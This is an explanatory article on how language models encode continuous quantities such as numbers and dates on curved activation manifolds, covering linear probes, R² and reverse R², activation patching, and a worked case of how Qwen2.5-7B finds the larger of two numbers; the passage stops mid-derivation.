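# How Language Models Encode Continuous Quantities on Curves, and What Linear Probes Can Read from Them

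## Quantities, directions and curves inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Text involves many quantities, such as prices, dates, distances and the number of characters already on a line, and a model that continues such text correctly has to represent them internally in some form. Researchers can often recover a quantity with high accuracy from a weighted sum of the model's internal values, as if the quantity were represented along a straight line. But the internal states for successive values, plotted in order, often trace a curve that bends through several dimensions.

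### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length (3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, a widely studied open model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. The running sum at a token position is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token.

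An *activation* is the set of values that an internal vector, usually the residual stream, takes on a given input. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the vector. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across all the entries, and it seldom lines up with any single entry.

### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model holds the year in which a historical event took place. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand event names, saves the activation x at the last token of each name, and looks for weights w and a constant b such that

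ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

comes as close as possible to the true year y. This weighted sum is a *linear probe*. "Close" usually means least squares: the fitting procedure picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors smallest. With thousands of weights and only a few thousand examples a probe can fit by accident, so researchers often penalise large weights (ridge regression) and score the probe on examples that they held back. The model itself does not change at any point.

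The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of the true values. R² is the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. A high R² can still leave errors that matter. For whole numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.98 corresponds to a typical error of about 4, which is good enough to tell 20 from 70 and useless for adding.

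When the target is a category rather than a number, the probe computes a score for each category, and researchers report the probe's accuracy. Either way, researchers must choose the *target function*, which is the function of the quantity that the probe is trained to predict. For the number 37, the target could be 37 itself, its logarithm, whether it is odd, or its sine at some period. Each target needs its own weights, and linear probes may predict one target easily and another not at all from the same activations.

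There are three reasons to use a weighted sum as the probe rather than a small neural network. First, a powerful probe may learn the task by itself instead of revealing something already present in the activations, a concern that Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace to Hewitt and Liang (2019). Second, the model's own layers begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so a later layer could also read whatever a linear probe can read. Third, flexible probes need more data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared three kinds of probe for social bias in 72 settings with 300 examples each. The linear probe detected the bias in 69 settings, a small neural network in 53, and a kernel method (another standard nonlinear classifier) in 46.

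### Features as directions

In this literature, a *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as that the text is in Arabic, that a film review is hostile, or that a number is 37. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that models represent features as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors from 2013, in which the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen". Lee and colleagues counted five papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

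In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished the weak form of the claim, that some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions, from the strong form, that all or the vast majority do. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, judged the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. The post mainly criticized an even bolder view, that each direction also has one meaning that a human can understand. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that it should have called that view wrong outright.

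If "all" is taken literally, a single feature that does not lie along a direction refutes the strong form. It does not refute the weak form, which only makes a claim about "some" features. Lee and colleagues conclude that the general question has no answer, and that a testable claim must name a model, a place inside it, a feature and a set of inputs. They also ask researchers to distinguish between the claim that a linear probe can read the feature from the activations and the claim that the model uses the represented feature to produce its output, which a probe alone cannot establish.

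Chris Olah noted in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that an influential definition of "linear" had combined the idea that each feature occupies a single dimension with the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Mathematical linearity means that the activation for several features together is the sum of their separate vectors, and that a more intense feature has a longer vector in the same direction. A feature represented on a curve needs more than one dimension, but it can still meet both conditions if changing its value turns the vector instead of stretching it. Olah thought these conditions were more fundamental than the one-dimension rule. A researcher can therefore reject the claim that every feature is a single direction and still use most linear methods.

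Models appear to represent far more features than they have dimensions. The standard explanation, *superposition*, is that features have nearly perpendicular directions and interfere little because only a few are active on any input. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea by giving each feature a small subspace instead of a single direction, which allows a feature to have a shape.

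### Features as curves

A wire wound into a coil has an *intrinsic dimension* of 1, because a single number, the distance from one end, is enough to locate any point on it. Its *embedding dimension* is 3, because the coil occupies three dimensions of space. Bending the same wire into a flat ring would reduce its embedding dimension to 2, and pulling it straight would reduce it to 1.

A *feature manifold* is the curve or surface that activations trace in activation space as a quantity varies. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define it precisely using a continuous one-to-one map from values to directions, so nearby values get nearby directions and no two values share a direction. The manifold therefore has the same connectedness as the quantity. The years of a century give a curve with two ends, the days of the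 year give a closed loop, and geographic locations, which take two coordinates, give a surface. These properties of the map don't determine how much the curve or surface bends.

Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle of weekdays is irreducible because knowing one coordinate of a point on the circle narrows the other to two values. Latitude and longitude, however, might split into two one-dimensional features.

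*Principal component analysis* (PCA) is the usual way to look at a manifold. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Researchers plot the first two or three components, or count how many they need to cover most of the variance, as a working estimate of the embedding dimension. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) needed six components to cover 95% of the variance for the curve on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the characters in a line. Two-dimensional plots can miss some of a manifold's shape. Modell and colleagues replotted the weekday and month activations of the model Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that the rings seen in two dimensions also weave through the third.

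### Tools for finding features and testing their use

PCA needs a set of inputs that someone has already sorted by the quantity of interest, or at least suspects of sharing one, but a *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions, and its training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number of active entries. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Each entry is a straight direction and cannot represent a whole curve, so several entries tend to cover the curve, each active over one stretch.

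None of this shows what the model does with a feature. For that, researchers intervene on the activations and watch the output.

*Activation patching* takes an activation from a run on one input and inserts it at the same place in a run on another. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, prompted Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of 3 and 10 and patched in activations from a run on 60 and 10. When the patch succeeded, the model answered 3 rather than 60, so the patch had carried over the position of the larger number. Patching results can vary a good deal with the choice of inputs and success measure, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions, repeating earlier methodological work.

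*Ablation* means removing a component or a subspace, for instance by setting it to zero, and measuring what the model can no longer do. If one ability gets worse and others don't, the model probably relied on the removed part for that ability. An ablated subspace may also hold other features in superposition, so researchers compare the effect with that of removing a random subspace of the same size.

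*Steering* adds a vector to an activation to change the model's output. Researchers often compute the vector by subtracting the average activation on one set of inputs from the average on a contrasting set. Adding a fixed vector moves the activation in a straight line, which suits a feature that lies along a direction. If a quantity is encoded on a strongly bent curve, the same step can move the activation off the curve, to a point that corresponds to no value of the quantity.

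### What people conclude from probes

Researchers use probes to test whether a model holds some piece of information. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), for example, uses linear classifiers to test whether models encode direction, angle and orientation. Auditors use probes to look for social bias. They and researchers usually take a good score to mean that the model represents the information, and a poor score, called a *null result*, to mean that it doesn't. Either conclusion can be wrong if the model encodes the information on a curve.

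A linear probe can score well even when the activations lie on a curve or a curved surface. In Gurnee and colleagues' study, the probe for character count reached an R² of 0.985, although the count lay on a rippled curve. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), which mainly studies vision models, includes a simulation in which points from a flat square were fed through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the points' coordinates almost perfectly. In a wider version, the activations formed a saddle-shaped surface, and the coordinates accounted linearly for only about a fifth of the activations' variance. A network trained to make the coordinates readable, with a penalty on large weights, had the same probe score, but its activations lay on a flat plane and the coordinates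 accounted for 99% of the variance.

A probe can score well without finding the direction that the model uses. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a minimal attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence. A ridge probe predicted the numbers from the model's vectors with an R² of 0.981. However, the cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the one that governed the model's comparisons was 0.216, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

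A poor score can be just as misleading, because the probe may have been trained on the wrong target. Lee and colleagues describe the best-known case, a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone scored only 62–75%, but probes on the same model for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. This kind of miss is easy to make when a quantity is encoded on a curve. On a ring, nearly every value that a weighted sum of the coordinates can take matches two points, one on each side, so no weighted sum can give the position around the ring, even though the ring encodes that position exactly. Gurnee and colleagues report that their early probing made little progress, which they attribute in hindsight to training probes for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly.

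### Three views of the curves

Researchers hold three main views of these curves. The first is that the model uses a straight direction and the curvature matters little to the task. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B compares numbers largely in this way, although the numbers lie on a curve. The second is that the model computes with the curve itself, and the evidence cited for it includes the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the helix of numbers that some models use for addition. The third is about where the curve comes from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that the model inherits it from text, where how often two months appear together depends on how far apart they are in the year. They find the same curves in simple word-embedding models that learn only from how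 often words appear together. An inherited curve could still be useful, and a model could compare along a line and add around a circle, so the views conflict only when applied to the same quantity and task. They differ on when a linear probe should recover the quantity and what its failure means, whether flattening the curve would change the model's behavior, and how much a method built for curves can read that a linear probe misses.

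## What a linear probe can read from a curve

A linear probe on a curved encoding can predict some functions of the quantity exactly, some roughly, and some no better than guessing the average. The shape of the curve determines which functions fall into each group.

### The rule for readable functions

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes the encoding of a quantity z as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a function of the quantity:

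φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

Here φ(z) is the point in activation space for the value z, and f₁(z) is how far that point lies along the direction u₁. Every curve can be written this way, up to a constant shift, with d equal to its embedding dimension. A straight line needs one direction and the function f₁(z) = z. A circle needs two directions, and its functions are the cosine and sine of the angle.

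At the point φ(z), a linear probe with weights w and constant b gives

w·φ(z) + b = (w·u₁)f₁(z) + … + (w·u_d)f_d(z) + b

Each w·u is a number, so for any weights w, the probe's output is a weighted sum of f₁ to f_d plus a constant. If the directions are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, the probe can produce every such sum, because for any coefficients c₁ to c_d, some w satisfies w·u₁ = c₁, w·u₂ = c₂ and so on. The directions don't have to be perpendicular. Without noise, then, these sums are exactly what a linear probe can read. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, proved a general version of this rule, in which the quantity can range over a surface or some other space instead of a line.

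Real activations also contain everything else the model represents at that token. Modell treats this as a second term added to φ(z) and assumes it is statistically independent of z. The term's average over inputs with the same z is then a constant, so a probe's average output is still a weighted sum of the same functions. The term scatters predictions around that average and lowers R², but it can't add a function to the list. If the independence assumption fails, a probe may predict z from something that is merely correlated with it.

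When a linear probe can't produce the target function exactly, the best probe outputs the closest function it can produce, and R² measures how close that is. Which function is closest depends on the values in the dataset and how often each occurs, so the same encoding and target can give different R² scores on different datasets.

### Ten digits in three encodings

Suppose a model places the digits 0 to 9 at equal steps around a circle, so that the digit n has the coordinates cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10). Every readable function rises and falls once per turn. The digit itself climbs steadily from 0 to 9 and then drops straight back to 0, and no weighted sum of one cosine and one sine does that. Least squares gives

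n̂ = 4.5 − cos(2πn/10) − 3.08 sin(2πn/10)

with an R² of about 0.63. The prediction is 3.5 for both 0 and 4, about 1.9 for both 1 and 3, and 5.5 for both 5 and 9. Yet each digit has its own angle, so the encoding has lost nothing.

If the same digits lie on a straight line instead, a linear probe can read only linear functions of the digit n. The best linear fit to parity, coded as 1 for odd and 0 for even, rises from 0.36 at the digit 0 to 0.64 at the digit 9, with an R² of about 0.03. Used as a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5, it gets six of the ten digits right.

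A helix that has a straight part and a part of period 2 makes both targets readable:

φ(n) = u₁n + u₂(−1)ⁿ

A circle of period 2 has only two positions at whole numbers, so the points zigzag along a line. A linear probe with weights w can return the number exactly, using w·u₁ = 1 and w·u₂ = 0, or its parity exactly (1 for even, −1 for odd), using w·u₁ = 0 and w·u₂ = 1.

| Encoding of the digits 0–9 | R² for the digit | R² for parity | R² for the digit squared |
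|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.63 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Straight line | 1 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Line plus period-2 part | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |

The square of the digit is on none of the three lists, but a linear probe on the straight line predicts it with an R² of 0.93, because the square rises almost linearly with the digit between 0 and 9. If the numbers run from −9 to 9, the R² drops to exactly 0. A high R² on its own therefore doesn't show that the target is one of the encoding's functions, since the target may only resemble one over the range tested.

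### Why a probe fails

A low score can mean that the model doesn't hold the quantity. It can also arise in several other ways, and the remedies differ.

The target may be missing from the list, as with the digit on the circle and parity on the line. More data won't help. On the circle, the score levels off at 0.63. A researcher can detect this kind of failure by plotting the predictions against the true values, because the points follow a bent line instead of scattering around a straight one.

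Another possibility is that the right component exists but is too faint. Suppose the helix above has perpendicular directions of length 1, and we shrink the period-2 part to a third of its size and add noise with a standard deviation of 1 along each direction. The best linear probe still predicts the number with an R² of 0.89, but its R² for parity is only about 0.12. Ridge regression can make this worse, because a probe needs weights three times as large to read a component a third of the size, and the penalty on those weights grows ninefold. Kutluozen and colleagues saw this when they probed an untrained copy of the image model DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The average R² was 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. Researchers may also discard a faint component before probing, by keeping only the first few principal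 components. Olah warned against this in the 2024 update from Anthropic, noting that even when a manifold looks clean in its leading components, the ones we are tempted to call noise may be essential to the geometry.

With a small dataset, a probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations, and it can also fail to read a quantity that is readable. With ten examples of each digit and 3,584 weights, least squares can fit all 100 training labels perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled. On new examples the probe may score near zero or below, even though the digit is a readable function. The perfect fit is possible because, as Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) note in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, some weighted sum sends linearly independent points to any labels, as long as there are no more points than dimensions. In their theory, each value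 has a cloud of activations because the rest of the input varies, and a weighted sum has to give the right answer across the whole cloud. The number of values it can handle per dimension falls as the clouds grow wider or spread into more dimensions. Modell estimates that a probe of this family might need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, and suggests reducing the dimension with PCA when there are fewer. That is reasonable advice, but it brings back the previous problem because PCA drops the faint components first.

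Having too few distinct values inflates the probe's score. If the average activations for the ten digits are linearly independent, a linear probe can read any function of the digit from them, even one that assigns the ten labels at random. Testing on new examples of the same ten digits won't reveal this problem. The researcher has to hold out every example of some values and check that the probe places those values correctly between their neighbours.

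Even a probe that passes such a check may fail outside its training range. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) describes a ridge probe trained to predict the number of items in lists of 3 to 10 items and tested on lists of 11 to 15. At every layer, the average prediction levelled off at about 9.9, and no rounded prediction was correct. But when trained on every length except one, the probe predicted the missing length correctly more than 70% of the time for lengths 11 to 14. So the count was roughly linear within the trained range, but no direction fitted to that range kept tracking the count beyond it. A sine curve shows how this can happen. Near zero, sin(2πn/40) is almost a straight line, and multiplying it by 6.37 gives n to within about 0.1 up to n = 3. The same formula gives 6.4 at n = 10 and 0 at n = 20.

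Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar limit in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution and studied how it encodes the mean it infers. The activations for means from 300 to 700 form a strongly bent curve. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 did progressively worse on pairs further along the curve. On its own, this is weak evidence of bending unless the probe's threshold moves with the pair, because a threshold fixed at 325 would put 400 and 450 on the same side even if the encoding were straight. Better evidence comes from a classifier they trained with one weight vector for each mean. These vectors turn gradually as the mean changes, whereas on a straight encoding the relevant parts of all of them would lie along one line.

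A linear probe can also fail because it is trained on the wrong target or applied in the wrong place. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes could recover the board from the Othello network mentioned earlier, while linear probes did poorly, and they inferred that the representation was nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg traced the failure to the choice of target, which was black and white instead of "mine" and "the opponent's". If m is 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and t is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then the disc's colour is the product m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and t gives their product, and if all four combinations are equally common, the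 best linear R² is 0. The linear probe for colour still reached about 75% because the labels also included empty squares, which are the same in both codings and can be read almost perfectly by a linear probe after the network's first attention step.

The token position matters because attention only carries information forward. Modell probed for release dates at the last token of phrases such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". At "Queen", the model has not yet reached the title, so the activation is the same for every song by the band, and no probe could do better than guess an average date.

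### When success proves too little

The opposite mistake is to read too much into a good score. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each score with a *floor*, the score that simple features of the input reach without the model, and a *ceiling*, the best score that the full input allows. It reports how much of the gap between them the probe covers. In one study, linear probes recovered the coordinates of places around the world from Llama-2's activations. Counts of short letter sequences in the place names alone predict those coordinates with an R² of 0.61. The probes cover 63–77% of the remaining gap, so the model does add something. For places in New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the published scores are 0.22 and 0.36, so these scores are no evidence of a city map inside the model. In Othello, a baseline that is given who placed each disc but does not compute flips gets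 80% of squares right. That beats the linear probe for black and white, but the linear probe for "mine" and "the opponent's" reaches 99% against a floor of 81%.

A floor of this kind detects information that is close to the surface of the input, but it doesn't settle whether the quantity has a prominent place in the representation. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that a successful linear probe doesn't show this either, though many people take it to, because even their wide random network had a forward R² (the ordinary probe score) close to 1. The rule above explains the high score. Each unit of a random network computes some arbitrary function of the inputs, and a weighted sum of enough units comes close to almost any smooth target. The paper proves a version of this in which the number of random features needed grows in proportion to the number of quantities and in inverse proportion to the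 squared error allowed.

To separate the two cases, they turn the regression around and predict the activation x from the quantity z:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖x − (Wz + μ)‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

W and μ are the best-fitting matrix and constant vector, x̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over inputs. Reverse R² is therefore the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the quantity explains. The earlier figures of about a fifth for the random network and 99% for the one trained with a penalty on large weights are reverse R² values. A network trained without the penalty had a reverse R² of 0.78, and all three had a forward R² of 1.000.

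The results for real image models are more mixed. On the drawn scenes, pretrained DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.88 for the positions and a reverse R² of 0.18, compared with a reverse R² of 0.02 for the untrained copy. The reverse score is limited because twelve position coordinates can explain only part of the variance in a representation of a whole scene. Relative to that limit, the pretrained model reached about a third of the possible score and the untrained one about a twentieth. Within the DINOv3 family, the larger models had higher forward scores and lower reverse ones. On two standard sets of test images, the pretrained model had a higher forward R² than its untrained copy but a lower reverse R². Reverse R² can therefore distinguish the effects of training from chance in many cases, but it is not a general measure of how well a model represents something.

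Reverse R² also penalises curves. Kutluozen and colleagues state that a quantity encoded faithfully along a curved manifold scores low on their tests. For example, if the activation contains nothing but the circle of ten digits, the reverse R² for the digit is only about 0.32, not far from that of the random network, even though the encoding is perfect. With the cosine and sine of the angle as predictors instead of the digit, the reverse R² is 1. A low reverse score therefore rules out a representation that is mainly linear in the quantity, but the remaining variance could come from other features or from the curvature. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest distinguishing these by measuring the intrinsic dimension or using a version of PCA that can follow curves.

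### A better target or a nonlinear probe

When a linear probe fails on a quantity that the model seems to represent, a researcher can train a linear probe on a different target or train a more flexible probe, such as a two-layer network, on the same target. These approaches test different claims, though people sometimes describe both as "going nonlinear".

For digits encoded on a circle, we can change the target from the digit to the cosine and sine of its angle, and fit a linear probe to each. Both probes are exact, and a fixed formula converts their outputs into an angle and then a digit without further training. Sinusoidal and circular probes for numbers work this way. Sometimes a simpler change of target is enough. If a model encodes the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 only through their logarithm, a linear probe for the number itself has an R² of about 0.75 when the numbers are evenly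 spread, and about 0.51 when they are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. A linear probe for the logarithm has an R² of 1 in both cases.

A linear probe that succeeds with a new target identifies a specific function that a later layer could read with one weighted sum. A successful nonlinear probe shows only that different values remain distinguishable, which is true of any encoding that gives each value its own point, however tangled. In Othello, the nonlinear probe for black and white reached 98% accuracy, which correctly indicated that the model represented the board, but the conclusion drawn about the format of that representation was wrong. The linear probe for "mine" and "the opponent's" gave Nanda and colleagues a direction they could add to the activations to flip a disc. The model's predicted moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared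 with 2.72 when the activations were left alone. Li and colleagues' more elaborate edit, which followed the nonlinear probe, left 0.12.

A classifier that computes one weighted sum for each value and chooses the largest still counts as a linear probe, because its only nonlinear step, the final comparison, has no learned parameters. On the circle, such a classifier can identify all ten digits if each weight vector points at its own digit, although no single weighted sum can output the digit. Sarfati and colleagues used this kind of classifier on the nine values of the inferred mean, and its accuracy rose from 87% at the first layer to 99% at the last.

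*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) studied linear probes for the logarithm of a number's size. A single linear probe worked on synthetic examples but was not always enough on text from scientific papers. As alternatives, the paper considers a two-layer network, several linear probes that each cover a different subspace, and fine-tuning the model until one linear probe works. Several linear probes would still show which directions hold the number in which contexts. Fine-tuning might produce a more useful model but would reveal little about how the original model encoded numbers.

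A researcher who doesn't know which function of the quantity the probe should predict can also learn that function from the data. Modell's Manifold Probe fits a smooth function of the quantity together with the probe's weights. This function is the only flexible part, and its input is just the quantity, which has one or two coordinates. The thousands of activation values still enter through a weighted sum. The function must have a fixed variance, because otherwise the fit could reach zero error by setting both the function and the weights to zero.

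## The view that the model uses a straight direction

Some tasks depend only on the order of a quantity's values. To decide whether 60 is larger than 10, a model needs a coordinate that rises with the number, and it doesn't need to know anything else about 60 or 10. Suppose the numbers lie on a bent curve φ(y), but the coordinate along one direction u, f(y) = u·φ(y), increases all the way along the curve. Then

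y₁ > y₂ exactly when f(y₁) − f(y₂) > 0

Projecting the curve onto the direction u removes its bends but keeps the numbers in order. A helix with a straight component has a direction that preserves order this way, but a closed ring doesn't. If a task needs only the order, a linear probe that recovers the number may therefore have found the direction the model uses.

### Earlier work on comparison

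Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 makes sense. On average, the total probability of the valid endings exceeded that of the invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points. A few attention heads copied the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in the last four layers raised the probability of later years. The inputs to these MLPs lay along a curve in order of year, yet removing the dimensions that held the curve changed performance little. When Hanna and colleagues removed everything a linear method could read about the year from the heads' output, the gap between valid and invalid endings fell only to 64.7 points. That result also counts against the straight-direction view, unless the year reached the MLPs by another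 route as well.

Interventions along fitted directions gave the view better support. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used partial least squares, a regression method that finds the few directions along which the activations vary most closely with the target. In Llama 2 13B, seven such directions predicted people's birth years with an R² of 0.91. Adding larger multiples of the first direction made the model give later birth years for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902. Heinzerling and Inui call this a monotonic representation, but the relationship is only approximately monotonic. As they moved the opposite way along it, the answer dropped to 1619, jumped to 1888 and ended at 1815.

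In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to comparisons, such as whether one person was born before another. They shifted the activation at the second name along the first fitted direction and counted how many answers changed. For birth and death years in Llama 3 8B, the shift changed clearly more answers than a random direction did. For latitude the difference was small, but the model got only about 56% of those questions right to begin with. Tests on birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. But the count includes every changed answer, whether or not it changed in the way the shift implied, and the study doesn't explain how the model compares the two values.

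### How Qwen2.5-7B finds the larger number

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues traced this step in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They gave the model one worked example, that the maximum of 12 and 4 is 12, and then asked for the maximum of two new numbers. The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. To map the geometry, they recorded activations for 1,000 random pairs in both orders, or 2,000 ordered pairs in total. Qwen reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, and the two numbers in each pair had different first digits, so the first digit of the answer shows which number the model selected.

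They ran the patching tests on 400 cases. Each case pairs a prompt containing two numbers, such as 99 and 61, with a second prompt in which a smaller number replaces the larger one, such as 12 and 61. They copied part of the activation from the first run into the second. As in the earlier example with 3 and 10, a successful patch carries over the position of the larger number, so the model answers 12 even though 61 is larger.

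For the pair 60 and 10, the layer-13 activation at the last digit of 60 lies on a visible curve, but its coordinate along a direction u rises with the number. The direction u comes from distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping the coordinate along it changes the answer as intended. Swapping the coordinate along u succeeded in 94% of the held-out cases. A second search from a different starting point found almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

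At the last digit of 10, layer 13 holds that number's coordinate along a direction v₂. The comparison needs both numbers in one place, and an attention head in layer 14 brings them together. From the position of 10, it attends to the first number, whatever its value, and writes a copy of that number's coordinate along a new direction v₁. The residual stream adds the copy to what is already there:

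x = v₁f₁(60) + v₂f₂(10)

The directions v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08, whereas u and v₂ are much more closely aligned. The change of direction matters because if both numbers used the same direction and scale, only the sum of their coordinates would remain, and 60 and 10 would be indistinguishable from 10 and 60.

Each pair of numbers corresponds to a point in the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂, and a straight line separates the pairs with a larger first number from the rest. When the researchers moved the activation around this plane, the boundary between the model's two answers was roughly parallel to that line.

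The model finishes the comparison in two steps, although a single weighted sum could do it from here. The relevant neurons in layer 14's MLP each respond in only part of the plane. Some detect that the numbers fall within a certain range, and others compare them within a range. Neurons in layer 15's MLP combine these local results into a global one, which is positive when the second number is larger and negative otherwise, as it is for 60 and 10. They write this result along one direction of the residual stream, and later layers output the number in the position this result indicates, here 60.

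The two MLPs have 37,888 neurons in total. The researchers ranked the neurons by estimated influence twice, once for cases where the first number changes and once for cases where the second does. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were in the top 20 both times. Holding these 12 at their unpatched values substantially weakened the effect of patching the plane.

The table gives the share of cases in which the model's next token was the first digit of the intended answer.

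| What the patch replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate along u (layer 13, first number) | 94.0% | – |
| Whole activation at the same place | 7.2% | – |
| Coordinate along v₁ (output of the copying head) | 46.0% | 0% |
| Coordinate along v₂ (layer 13, second number) | 0% | 79.0% |
| Both coordinates in the v₁–v₂ plane | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole layer-14 activation at the second number | 82.5% | 98.5% |
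| Comparison result (one direction, layer 15) | 100% | 65.5% |

The strongest evidence for the view is that the plane does almost as well as the whole layer-14 activation, although it has only 2 of the activation's 3,584 dimensions. But the second row shows that the rest of the activation also has an effect, because the answer seldom switched when the patch at the first number copied the rest along with u.

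In one case, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues patched a prompt containing 71 and 52 with activations from a run on 71 and 89. Replacing only the coordinate along v₂ made the model answer 52. Replacing the whole layer-13 activation at that position made it answer 59, which combines the first digit of 52 with the last digit of 89. Across all cases, patching the whole activation produced the right first digit 98% of the time but the right number only 11.5% of the time. Patching v₂ alone produced the right first digit 79% of the time and the right number 78.5% of the time. So v₂ affects which number the model chooses without disturbing its digits, which depend on other parts of the activation.

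With three numbers, the model seems to extend the same procedure. At the second and third numbers, it computes whether that number is the largest so far, and an attention head in layer 20 combines the results at the end of the prompt. The evidence here is weaker because patches didn't change the final answer often enough to analyse, so the researchers measured shifts in the scores of the possible answers instead.

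### In what sense the direction is linear

The functions f₁ and f₂ don't have to be straight lines. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues call the representation linear because the model encodes each number along one direction and adds the two encodings. The coordinate along that direction can rise quickly at first and then more slowly, and they summarise its trend with a logarithm. If it were exactly logarithmic, the step from 10 to 20 would be as long as the step from 40 to 80. Every comparison would still be correct, because the logarithm always increases. For evenly spread two-digit numbers, a probe restricted to that direction would predict the number itself with an R² of about 0.93.

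Other studies find a compressed scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured distances between the activations for numbers from 1 to 1,000 in three models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the later half of the layers, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained these distances better than differences between the numbers themselves. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found the compression with PCA but not with partial least squares, which fits its directions to the target and so can hide uneven spacing.

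The shape of f₁ and f₂ also affects how easily the model can compare close numbers. The boundary y₁ = y₂ is a straight line in the plane only if one function is a stretched and shifted copy of the other. Otherwise the boundary bends, and neurons that each handle a small region could follow it better than a single weighted sum.

### Order and identity

After finding the larger number, a model must also identify it. Hindupur, Fel and Ba studied both steps in the minimal attention model described earlier, which outputs the largest number so far in sequences of 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000. Each number i has a learned vector Eᵢ. The attention score between two numbers is the dot product of their vectors, up to a constant, so the model must find the maximum using only dot products. A linear readout without constants then identifies the number by scoring each candidate j with the dot product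 of the retrieved vector and a second learned vector Uⱼ.

Suppose the current number q is smaller than the maximum m. To select m rather than itself, q must give it a higher score:

E_q·E_m > E_q·E_q

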